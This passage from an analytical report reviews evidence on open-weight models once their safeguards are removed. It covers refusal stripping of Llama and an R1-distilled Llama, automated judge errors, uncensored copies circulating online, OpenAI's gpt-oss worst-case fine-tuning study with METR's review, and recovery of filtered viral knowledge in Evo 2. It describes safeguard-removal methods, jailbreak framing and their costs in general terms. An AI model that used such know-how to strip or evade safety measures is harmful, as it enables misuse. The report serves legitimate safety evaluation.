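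The stripped copies did slightly worse than the originals on the harmless tasks. The losses of two and three tasks were not statistically significant, but with only 24 tasks the study could easily have missed real damage.

### Why the chat refusals did not carry over

With the same weights, the released 70B model refused 100% of the harmful requests in chat but only 25% of them when it had tools. As an agent, it completed nearly two-thirds of the tasks, which could not have been predicted from its chat refusal rate alone.

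Lermen and colleagues conclude that Meta's safety training did not generalise well to agents. Meta had presumably taught the model to refuse mainly through examples of conversation, in which it answers questions. An agent instead reads a long description of its tools, then chooses one and fills in the details. Some evidence on chat models suggests that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. If so, a reply that has to open with a plan or a command may not trigger a refusal. The requests also differed somewhat, because in chat the model had to give advice about a task and with tools it had to do the task.

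Every run, with or without tools, began with a message encouraging the model to disregard its rules. This probably raised the released agents' compliance, but it can't explain the difference between the two settings.

These results don't contradict what Meta said about Llama 3, because Meta's main claims concerned uplift over the internet and comparisons with other models. But a developer that claims its model refuses harmful requests needs to specify the setting, and a chat test alone would have been badly misleading here.

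Lermen and colleagues propose that developers test each model once for refusals and again, with the refusals removed, for what it can do. They criticise Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* for testing cyber risk without trying to remove the safeguards. The criticism seems fair for Meta's trial with volunteers but not for its phishing simulation, which used a version of Llama 3 without safety tuning. Their own agent study follows the proposal only in part, since its harmful tasks measure little beyond the model's willingness to comply.

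### A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, in January 2025. It also released several smaller models that it had made by training existing open models on text generated by R1, a form of distillation. One was a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights.

In *Illusory Safety*, a FAR.AI article from February 2025, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues fine-tuned this distilled Llama to remove its refusals. Before fine-tuning, the model refused almost every request in their test, and its harmfulness score was at most 6%. Afterwards it seldom refused and scored above 80%. The score comes from StrongREJECT, the automated judge that FAR.AI also used for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and reflects both how often the model answered and how specific and convincing its answers seemed.

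The team tried more than 30 versions of the attack. Seven of them got an answer even to the request that was refused most often, so no type of harmful request in the test was consistently refused.

Murphy and colleagues did not fine-tune the full R1. They planned to do so in a later paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), but it tests no DeepSeek model. The February result therefore concerns a Llama model trained to imitate R1. This makes it more plausible that someone could remove R1's safeguards too, but it is very little evidence of what R1 could do without them.

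### A judge that missed the damage

One copy of the distilled model scored even higher than the one FAR.AI reported, refusing only 1.7% of requests and reaching a harmfulness score above 93%. The researchers read its answers and found that the model had stopped reasoning and that answer quality had fallen considerably.

The judge missed this degradation and rated the answers as almost perfectly specific and convincing. Because refusals score zero, the overall score is the share of requests answered multiplied by the average rating of the answers. The overall score was at least 0.93 and the model answered 98.3% of the requests, so the average rating must have been at least 0.93/0.983, or about 0.95 out of 1.

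StrongREJECT does not compare replies against a correct answer, so it can miss mistakes that the original model would have caught by reasoning before it answered. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the judge does not assess whether answers are correct or comprehensive and is not a true test of harmful capability.

The judge made a related mistake when FAR.AI tested jailbreaks. An automated jailbreak had turned a request for help deceiving a doctor into a vague question about a character in a story. The judge gave the answer a high harmfulness score, although it would have been of little use for deceiving a doctor.

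Such mistakes matter most when researchers make many copies and keep the one the judge scores highest. Suppose, hypothetically, that one copy gets 93% from the judge and 30% on a hazard evaluation, while another gets 82% and 50%. Researchers who kept the first copy would report 30% and make the original model look much weaker than it is.

FAR.AI avoided this problem by reading the answers from the copy whose results it reported. The answers were typically detailed, and FAR.AI says some included reasoning. This suggests that others did not, so even this copy may have lost part of the reasoning ability that made R1 notable.

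### R1 as DeepSeek released it

The full R1 answered many dangerous requests even though it had not been modified. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports R1's results on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, alongside those of DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on.

| Model | All requests answered harmfully (%) | Chemical and biological requests answered harmfully (%) |
|---|---|---|
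| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0 | 46.4 |

The figures for chemical and biological requests match 1 and 13 out of 28, so the set was probably small, but the gap is still too large to be explained by chance. DeepSeek seems to have weakened the model's refusals on this subject while turning V3 into a reasoning model. When R1 itself wrote jailbreaks for the HarmBench requests, its overall compliance rate rose from 30% to 72.5%.

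The distilled Llama is also a poor guide to how often R1 refuses. Before fine-tuning, the distilled model refused nearly every request in FAR.AI's test, whereas the full R1 answered almost half of the HarmBench requests about chemical and biological weapons. The two tests used different requests, which may explain some of the difference.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rates the model's inherent safety as moderate, comparable to a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It gives a higher rating to R1 combined with the company's "risk control system", but people who run the weights themselves can leave that system out. DeepSeek also warns that jailbreaks can lead R1 to produce dangerous content, that better reasoning makes the resulting plans more workable, and that further fine-tuning could compromise the model's protections.

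### Copies already in circulation

Models with their safeguards already removed are often available to download. Lermen and colleagues found 771 models on one public repository whose names indicated that someone had edited out their refusals. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 modified models from the same repository and five unmodified ones with requests on subjects such as election disinformation, crime and ways around regulation. On average, the modified models complied with about 74% of the requests, compared with about 19% for the unmodified models.

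Compliance varied considerably around these averages. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 16% of requests as released, while a copy of its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, complied with 57% after its safeguards were removed. A 14-billion-weight model distilled from R1 complied with 41% as released and 59% after modification. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 49 requests, so that rise would be only nine requests. A modified 32-billion-weight model, also distilled from R1, complied with 73%. By this measure, many of the copies in circulation are less thoroughly stripped of safeguards than the ones researchers make, although the two groups were tested on different requests.

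Damage to the modified models may explain some of the shortfall. Sokhansanj found more errors and nonsense in their replies, probably because modification had made the models unstable. He counted such replies as failures to comply, which lowered the compliance rate, whereas in FAR.AI's experiment a damaged model received the higher score. Damage can therefore raise or lower a compliance figure, depending on how badly the answers deteriorate and on the scoring criteria.

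The most recent figures come from the London-based organisation Tech Against Terrorism. Its director, Adam Hadley, described the pilot of its benchmark for terrorist misuse in the July 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point. The team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them with open weights. Each test was a single written question with no follow-up or jailbreak. The questions came in three versions, which stated a harmful purpose, a research purpose or no purpose. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, with the technical content unchanged.

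Two of the 27 models had had their safeguards removed and been published by other people, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If the responses were split evenly, each model gave about 92, so these rates are fairly precise for the questions asked. But the pilot covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse, and all the questions were in English, according to Tech Against Terrorism's press release for the benchmark, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026).

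The benchmark tried to measure usefulness as well as willingness. For each question, the team ran equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded how much the model's answer added. About a third of all responses gave what the team considered usable help beyond an ordinary search. The comparison is useful, but it is between texts rather than people, so it does not measure uplift in the way the controlled trials do.

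The team did not publish separate results for how much the two stripped models' answers added to a web search. It had tested both models against their standard counterparts, so comparing these results within each pair would have shown whether removing refusals released useful help or merely more text. Tech Against Terrorism warns that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating", and the 89% and 100% figures are not safety ratings either. The article does not name the two models, so nobody can use the results to check a particular developer's claim.

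In CTC Sentinel, Hadley also says he knows of no developer of a major open-weight model that has published an attempt to remove the model's safeguards, but OpenAI had published one for gpt-oss the year before.

### What the tests established about R1

These tests filled part of a gap in disclosure by showing how readily R1 answers dangerous requests as released and how easily someone could remove the refusals from a model distilled from it. DeepSeek made no worst-case claim when it released R1, so the tests could not refute one. FAR.AI's result agrees with DeepSeek's warning about fine-tuning. The HarmBench results do not contradict DeepSeek's "moderate" rating, because the comparison did not include GPT-4o.

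There appears to be no published hazard evaluation of R1 with its refusals removed. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested two small models distilled from R1, but did not evaluate hazards either. The closest evaluation is from OpenAI, where Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, an updated version of R1, without changing the latter's weights. Models besides gpt-oss also refused the long-form questions about biological threats, so the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers.

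On those questions, R1-0528 scored within the margin of error of the gpt-oss copy that OpenAI had trained on biology, and that copy had outscored human experts. On a separate set of biology tests from SecureBio, R1-0528 with web browsing averaged roughly three to five points below OpenAI's modified versions of gpt-oss. Jailbreaks can make answers worse, so a copy with its safeguards removed and specialist training added might well have scored higher.

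The R1-0528 result is much better evidence about danger than any of the compliance figures for R1, because it depends on whether the answers were right. If DeepSeek had promised that no version of R1 would approach expert level on such questions, this result would have cast serious doubt on the promise.

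## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss and its outside review

Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI made a worst-case claim when it published its weights. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers simulated an attacker by removing the model's refusals and then training it to be as capable as they could make it at biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version fell short of the level of danger OpenAI calls "High". Wallace and colleagues, who describe the study, tested a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

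### What "High" means

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, defines "High" as capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats. The researchers did not measure what novices could do with the model. They compared its test scores with those of human experts and of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below "High".

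The comparison with o3 matters most to the argument. If o3 is below "High" and the modified gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, then the modified model is below "High" too. OpenAI compared the two models in this study but took o3's rating from an earlier decision, so any mistake in that rating would carry over to gpt-oss.

That decision was fairly close. According to METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study, o3 beat the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. In July 2025, OpenAI had started to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 also scored 43.8% on a test of virology troubleshooting, on which expert virologists averaged 22.1%. o3 outperformed 94% of them on questions in their own specialisms, so a model weaker than o3 can still contain a great deal of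 virology knowledge.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect training material on dangerous subjects and has a seven-figure US dollar computing budget. This attacker cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do a lot of further training on an existing one. To imitate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's best training methods.

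Outsiders have worked with far less than a million dollars. Lermen and colleagues and the organisers of the 2023 hackathon each used a copy of Llama 2 whose refusals had cost roughly $200 to remove, about 1/5,000 of that amount.

The choice of attacker changes what "worst case" means. Let *M*(*b*) be the highest score that an attacker with budget *b* could reach. A rich attacker can do anything a poor one can, so

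*M*($200) ≤ *M*($1,000,000).

In the invented example, removing refusals brought the model to 45 and specialist training brought it to 58. Suppose the first step cost $200, the second cost $1 million, and nobody could do better for the money. If the danger threshold were 50 instead of 60, an attacker who could afford only the first step couldn't make the model dangerous, but one who could also afford the second could. A developer could therefore make almost any model look safe by assuming a poor enough attacker, and OpenAI deserves credit for assuming a rich one.

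If an outsider with $200 pushed gpt-oss over the threshold, OpenAI's claim would be false by a wide margin, but if they failed, we would learn very little about what someone could do with a million dollars.

Bengio and colleagues give a reason to prefer the stronger assumption. Many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, so the main concern is highly motivated malicious actors. But "High" in biology refers to help for novices, and no novice could do what OpenAI's researchers did, so the danger is that a capable group modifies the model and a novice then uses the result.

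Whoever modifies the model might not be malicious. METR points out that OpenAI's assumptions exclude the case of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could download that version for free, without needing the budget to retrain the model.

Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave such assumptions implicit or specify them inconsistently. He proposes that they define six attributes of the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description covers skill, infrastructure and money reasonably well but does not specify how many people the attacker has or how long they can work.

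### Two separate modifications

The first modification only removed refusals. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desired answers, and rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero. Wallace and colleagues report that this kind of training can preserve a model's scores on graduate-level science questions.

Yamaguchi and colleagues had much less success with the smaller gpt-oss model, whose reasoning suffered when they erased its refusal direction. The results don't conflict, because the two teams used different methods on models of different sizes. But the results do suggest that OpenAI's copy is a better basis for a worst-case test than one edited with few resources.

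In the second modification, the researchers tried to make the model more capable in each subject separately. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser to answer questions. They gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill in which it was furthest behind human experts. For cyber security, they had it practise on hacking puzzles, using a command line and a browser.

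OpenAI did not run an equivalent test for AI self-improvement, the third risk in its framework. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss was too far from "High" in that category for extra training to matter.

The researchers tested the copy without refusals as well as the specialised copies. This is good practice because comparing them all with the released model separates the effect of refusals from the effect of specialist training.

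### Biology results

OpenAI used four biology tests of its own. The table shows the results Wallace and colleagues reported on each for the copy trained for biology, with expert baselines from the study and from OpenAI's model card.

| Test | Expert baseline | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | About level with all three |
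| Hands-on knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

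The modified model answered biology questions well but was weaker at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. Extra training on laboratory procedures did not bring it up to the experts' level.

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to be meaningful. In OpenAI's model card, o3 comes first on that test, possibly because the card reports results for the final version of gpt-oss and the study used an earlier one.

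Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using a browser, while the specialist material added less. The million-dollar budget therefore matters less in practice, because the released gpt-oss could already use a browser. Someone who cheaply removed its refusals and connected it to the web might achieve most of the same improvement.

The small effect of specialist training has two possible explanations, and the study cannot distinguish between them. gpt-oss may already have been close to the best it could do, in which case OpenAI's scores are near the true maximum. Or the training may not have been very good. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and did not fully cover the necessary skills, and that further training on raw text, including the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have improved the model more.

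They tried to improve the score on the hands-on knowledge test by having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer, but this did not help. Voting removes random mistakes but not consistent ones. If a model chooses the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a large enough vote will nearly always pick the wrong answer. The failure of voting therefore suggests that many of the model's mistakes on this test were consistent.

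The expert baselines are also rough. For TroubleshootingBench, 12 biologists with doctorates each answered questions on 52 procedures, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile score as the baseline, roughly the third-best score in the group. A different group of 12 biologists could easily have produced a baseline several points higher or lower.

### Cyber results

Training for hacking achieved much less. OpenAI's main test was a set of professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The specialised copy scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card.

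Removing refusals and giving the model a browser had helped in biology, but Wallace and colleagues explain that neither helped much on the cyber tests. The released model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found information that helped it make progress in only 4%.

The model failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, gave up on promising approaches and guessed. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks, so the researchers were not surprised that further training on hacking puzzles did not fix these problems.

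Better supporting software might have raised the cyber scores. The researchers used simple set-ups with a single agent, and they cite work in which systems that track progress and divide tasks among several agents did better. Such software had also greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's success at exploiting software flaws. OpenAI tried a few alternatives, including having the model choose among several possible next steps, but none added more than four points. Its cyber result is still a less convincing estimate of the model's maximum capability than its biology result, because others had already found ways to reduce the kind of failures it saw.

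An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how far repetition would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve in which the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*).

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model with *p* = 5% has a 46% chance of succeeding within 12 attempts. If *α* is 0.5, 12 attempts are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones (the square root of 12), and the chance falls to 16%.

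On OpenAI's fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts could be practical for an attacker privately searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on someone else's live system. The figure is very uncertain. The model card describes 16 runs per challenge, and if the curve was fitted to those, the estimate extrapolates to more than 20 times the number of attempts observed.

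OpenAI's hardest cyber test used five "ranges", simulated networks in which the model had to carry out a whole attack. Without help, every model scored zero, including o3. Wallace and colleagues imply that some models succeeded when given hints, but OpenAI's model card states that none did. The researchers expected a human professional to solve all five, so the zeros are good evidence that gpt-oss, as they set it up, could not run such an attack alone.

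But scores of zero don't show which model is more capable. If specialist training had taken gpt-oss from a third of the way through an attack to two-thirds, it would have scored zero both times. The range results therefore support the claim that gpt-oss was below "High" in cyber security, but they can't show whether the training brought it closer to that level.

### The comparison with other open models

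OpenAI's marginal-risk claim depends on a comparison with three competing models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI did not give any of them the training it gave gpt-oss. OpenAI also notes in the web version of the model card that it tested them without a browser on the long-form questions, while gpt-oss had one.

Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to train every rival model. This does not weaken the claim on the two tests where a rival matched the modified gpt-oss anyway, and it hardly matters on ProtocolQA, where gpt-oss was only slightly ahead.

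TroubleshootingBench is harder to reconcile with the claim. Both the modified gpt-oss and the original did significantly better on it than any rival model, so malicious training cannot fully explain the lead. The browser might account for some of it, although the experts had chosen or altered the procedures so that nobody could find them online. This test is also the closest to practical laboratory work and the only one OpenAI built from scratch for this study. A reader who gave it more weight than the other tests could reasonably conclude that gpt-oss did advance what open models could do in biology.

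In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-oss may have added a small amount of new biological capability. In the version presented at a 2026 conference, they wrote that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, the non-profit that had helped run the Llama 2 hackathon, to test the modified model on four of SecureBio's question sets. These covered work with particular human pathogens, common molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and knowledge that only a few specialists have.

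Wallace and colleagues found that, on average, the modified copies of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and a few points better than R1-0528. OpenAI's model card places the modified model below o3 in "overall reliability and depth", which is more favourable to OpenAI's case. The card also mentions design problems, agent tasks and manual probing by experts, so the two may summarise different results.

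Because o3 was so close to the threshold, "about as well as o3" is a weaker result for OpenAI than "below o3". Sampling error makes the exact order uncertain. A score of 40% on the 101-question virology set has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way. The average over all four sets is more reliable, but probably not enough to separate two similar models.

SecureBio's review addresses the possibility that OpenAI's own tests missed some of what the model could do. It doesn't address whether OpenAI trained the model badly, because SecureBio examined the copy that OpenAI had trained. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so the only rival it included was R1-0528, which again had no malicious training.

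### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its methods before it finished the study. METR made 17 recommendations and considered six of them urgent. By its account, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's own table shows only eight.

The model card gives different totals again. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the reviewers combined, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent. If 17 of the 22 came from METR, the other reviewers made only five, too few to supply the six urgent ones needed to reach 12. The organisations evidently counted differently, so the share of recommendations acted on is a poor measure of the study's quality.

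After the outside review, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had exaggerated the models' performance, gave gpt-oss more relevant training for that test, and reported how much of the change in scores was due to refusals. It also added TroubleshootingBench. These changes improved the study, and without METR, readers would probably not have known about the exaggerated ProtocolQA results.

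METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent items. It was more satisfied with the attempts to bring out the model's abilities, where OpenAI implemented five of seven recommendations, than with the range of tests, where OpenAI implemented two of six.

One urgent item was for OpenAI to clarify its assumptions about attackers with few resources. METR accepted the published study's description of the attacker as an answer, but that attacker is rich, and the study does not estimate what a poor one could achieve or how much it would cost. The closest evidence is the scores of the copy without refusals. Even these may be too high for a poor attacker, because OpenAI's researchers made that copy with better tools than such a person would have.

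METR considered one item, the definition of "High", only partly addressed. It had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning thresholds it had fixed before seeing the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Its published position is that the decision is holistic, based on test results, safeguards and other evidence.

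In the notation used for worst-case claims, OpenAI asserted that *M* < *T* but did not publish *T*, which is the most serious gap in the claim from an outsider's point of view. The model card calls the experts' 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench an "indicative threshold", but OpenAI has not committed to treating a model that passes it as "High". o3 had passed three such baselines without being classed as "High". If an outsider's version of gpt-oss scored 45% on TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI could accept the result and still maintain that the model was below "High".

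Even the published baselines are not entirely clear. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% on ProtocolQA as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the OpenAI model card describes it as the experts' consensus score and gives 42% as the median. It matters which baseline OpenAI uses, because a model that scored 45% would beat the median expert but fall short of 54%.

### Reviewing a method and repeating a test

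METR reviewed the study without testing gpt-oss. It read an early draft, a description of the training material, and transcripts from a modified copy of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model on which the researchers had first tried their method. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss, and METR read the published paper. METR says it did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

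A review of this kind can find weaknesses in a plan, such as a missing test or training material that doesn't match the skill being tested, but not most errors in carrying it out. If a fault in OpenAI's software had made the training less effective, the published scores would have been too low, and a reviewer who saw only the description could not have known. To find such a fault, someone would have to train another copy and get a different result.

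OpenAI asked outsiders to review its experiments rather than run their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for these experiments, so an outside attempt would probably have revealed little about the worst case. This is a fair point about the full study but less persuasive about biology, where removing refusals and adding a browser produced most of the improvement, and outsiders can do both. OpenAI could also have run extra training that the reviewers designed and let them test the result.

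The terms of the review also limited it, since OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, with data it could obtain. This would have ruled out a proper trial with novices, the most direct way to find out whether a model gives them meaningful uplift.

METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions but led to one material edit. METR had mentioned differences between the early draft and the published paper in its discussion of the criteria for "High", and OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers its drafts confidential.

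METR deserves credit for disclosing this edit, and it still criticised the unpublished thresholds. But the deleted passage concerned the least transparent part of OpenAI's claim, and readers cannot tell whether the earlier draft contained anything important. OpenAI's published contract excerpts make its written approval of outside assessors' work a standard condition, and they treat the output of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews such work for confidentiality and accuracy, and that no payment to assessors depends on their results.

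None of these conditions apply to someone who downloads gpt-oss today. That person can modify the model, test it and publish the results without asking OpenAI.

### Outside tests since the release

More than a year after the release, no independent group seems to have removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals or trained it on dangerous subjects and then published a hazard evaluation. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed refusals from the smaller gpt-oss model, but they measured compliance and general reasoning rather than hazards.

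The most useful outside results are from Meta, which tested gpt-oss-120b as a comparison for its own Code World Model. Meta found a pattern similar to OpenAI's, with the model strong at virology troubleshooting, weak at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and unable to complete a simulated break-in. Meta did not modify the model, so these scores are only a starting point for a worst-case estimate. They are consistent with OpenAI's claim and slightly support its account of the model's strengths and weaknesses.

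The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) may also have tested gpt-oss. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) refers to internal tests of unnamed open models released between January and September 2025. Those models trailed the best closed models by six to ten months.

OpenAI is partly responsible for the lack of outside tests. The long-form biology questions, TroubleshootingBench and the cyber ranges are not public, so outsiders cannot run the same tests. OpenAI has good reasons to keep them private, since publication could help attackers and would let future models train on the answers. But outsiders using other tests would have no published threshold to compare their results with. Interest has probably also faded because newer open models are much more capable.

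OpenAI's claim is plausible on the present evidence, and nothing published contradicts it. That evidence comes mainly from one serious test by OpenAI itself. It more strongly supports the claim that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than o3 than the claim that both were below "High".

### How later models changed the comparison with o3

In August 2025, o3 was among the best models available, so "below o3" suggested that gpt-oss was some way behind the frontier. o3 has since fallen far behind. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this 2026 OpenAI model scored higher on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests than any model it had previously tested. When SecureBio announced a public dashboard of its results, it said that frontier models had passed its human-expert baselines and were still improving.

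This progress does not make the original claim less true, because "High" is meant to be an absolute level. A model that was below it in 2025 stays below it when OpenAI or another company builds something better. But the progress does make a comparison with the frontier much less reassuring. A developer who announced in late 2026 that its open model was "below the frontier" might be describing a model far more capable than o3.

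Open models have also advanced. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short cyber tasks. AISI also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 until the eleventh of 32 steps, then stalled. AISI counts the steps a model completes, so its test can capture partial progress that OpenAI's all-or-nothing ranges would have missed. Because the two sets of ranges differ, the results don't show exactly how much better GLM-5.2 is than gpt-oss.

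Stronger models could also raise the worst case for gpt-oss itself. OpenAI used o3 to produce some of the material for the biology training, and an attacker in 2026 could use a better model to do the same. *M* therefore depends on attackers' tools as well as the weights, and OpenAI's estimate applies to the tools of 2025. In practice, an attacker with a stronger open model would have little reason to improve gpt-oss instead of using the stronger model directly.

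For the same reason, gpt-oss probably adds less danger to what is already available than it once did, while the danger from open models as a whole has grown, as Wallace and colleagues warned it might. They also expected that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace. Comparing each new model with the last one would not show when that happened, so developers would need to compare modified copies with a fixed, published standard, which OpenAI has not yet provided.

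## Claims that dangerous knowledge was left out of training

OpenAI supported its claim about gpt-oss by testing modified copies. Some developers instead filter hazardous material out of the training data and argue that their model cannot help anyone make a dangerous virus because it never learned about such viruses. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited this filtering to justify publishing a model's weights.

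Developers most often make this claim about specialised biological models, which predict and generate DNA or protein sequences. These models do not hold conversations, so refusal training makes little sense for them. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calls filtering the safeguard of choice for such models. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

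### Why the check is further training

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is supposed to leave a model unable to help with dangerous tasks, so a developer who relies on it is claiming that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Evaluators can test that claim by training the model further and seeing whether the missing skill appears. Removing the model's safeguards and checking whether it complies is not enough, because a model can comply with a request without having the skill to fulfill it.

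Filtering had an effect if the filtered model scores lower on a hazard evaluation than an otherwise identical model trained on all the data. Researchers usually look for the least further training the filtered model needs to match the unfiltered model's score. They call reaching that score recovery.

A model can recover all the skill that filtering removed and still not be dangerous. Suppose the filtered model's score *f* is 20 and the unfiltered model's score *u* is 60. If the danger threshold is 40, an attacker needs to recover only half of the lost skill. If the threshold is 80, even full recovery leaves the model below it. Easy recovery refutes the claim that filtering keeps a model safe, but the model may still be safe because it would lack dangerous skill even without filtering.

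### BioRiskEval and Evo 2

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of three tests, and applied it to a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

The first test uses perplexity to measure how well the model predicts the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Perplexity is roughly the number of letters the model is choosing between at each position. DNA has four letters, so guessing gives a perplexity of 4, while perfect prediction gives 1. The team trained Evo 2 further on some species of a genus, a group of closely related species, and tested it on a held-back species. In both genera they tried, perplexity on the held-back species fell to the level Evo 2 achieves on harmless DNA from its original training. This took 0.72 hours on one H100, a processor used in data centres.

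The skill did not generalize far. When the team held back a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, perplexity fell by about 20% in one family but stayed above the harmless level, and it did not fall significantly in the other. Both attempts used at least 20 times as much training as the earlier one.

The second test measures how well the model ranks mutations by their effect on a virus, using about 156,000 mutations that laboratories had already measured. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. Evo 2 averaged 0.034 as released and 0.164 after 28.9 hours of further training on one H100. The later score is close to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers did not filter out these viruses.

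Wei and colleagues also found signs that Evo 2 had contained some of the information all along. They left Evo 2 unchanged and fitted a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to its internal activations. The probe reached a correlation of 0.159 on the mutations. In BioRiskEval's third test, which concerns how lethal influenza strains are in mice, a probe reached 0.46.

A probe learns from examples with known answers, so some of its success may come from those examples rather than from the model being probed. To check this, the team ran the same probes on Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model with no training on DNA sequences. Evo 2 scored 53% higher on mutations and 77% higher on lethality, which implies scores of about 0.10 and 0.26 for Llama. Evo 2 clearly contains useful information that Llama lacks, but Llama still reached more than half of Evo 2's score on both tasks.

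None of these scores is high. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.164 means the model puts a random pair of mutations in the right order about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. BioRiskEval also ignores the sign of the correlation, so a model that ranked mutations backwards would get credit. Matching ESM-2 is not strong evidence of skill either, since Maiwald and colleagues note that it does poorly on viral proteins compared with other protein models. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a plain-language account by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes Evo 2's mutation predictions as far too weak for reliable malicious use.

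The recovery in under an hour is the most striking result, but it was measured by perplexity, which may be a poor guide to more dangerous skills. When the team trained Evo 2 on influenza genomes, perplexity dropped sharply but the lethality predictions barely improved. BioRiskEval is good evidence that Evo 2's filter can be partly undone, but weak evidence that Evo 2 is dangerous afterward.

It also leaves *u* unknown, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) has the same gap. In that paper, Black, Hanke and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 harmful human viruses. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this improved some of the model's dual-use abilities, but that nobody knows how well an unfiltered model would have done.

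### The AI Security Institute's protein models

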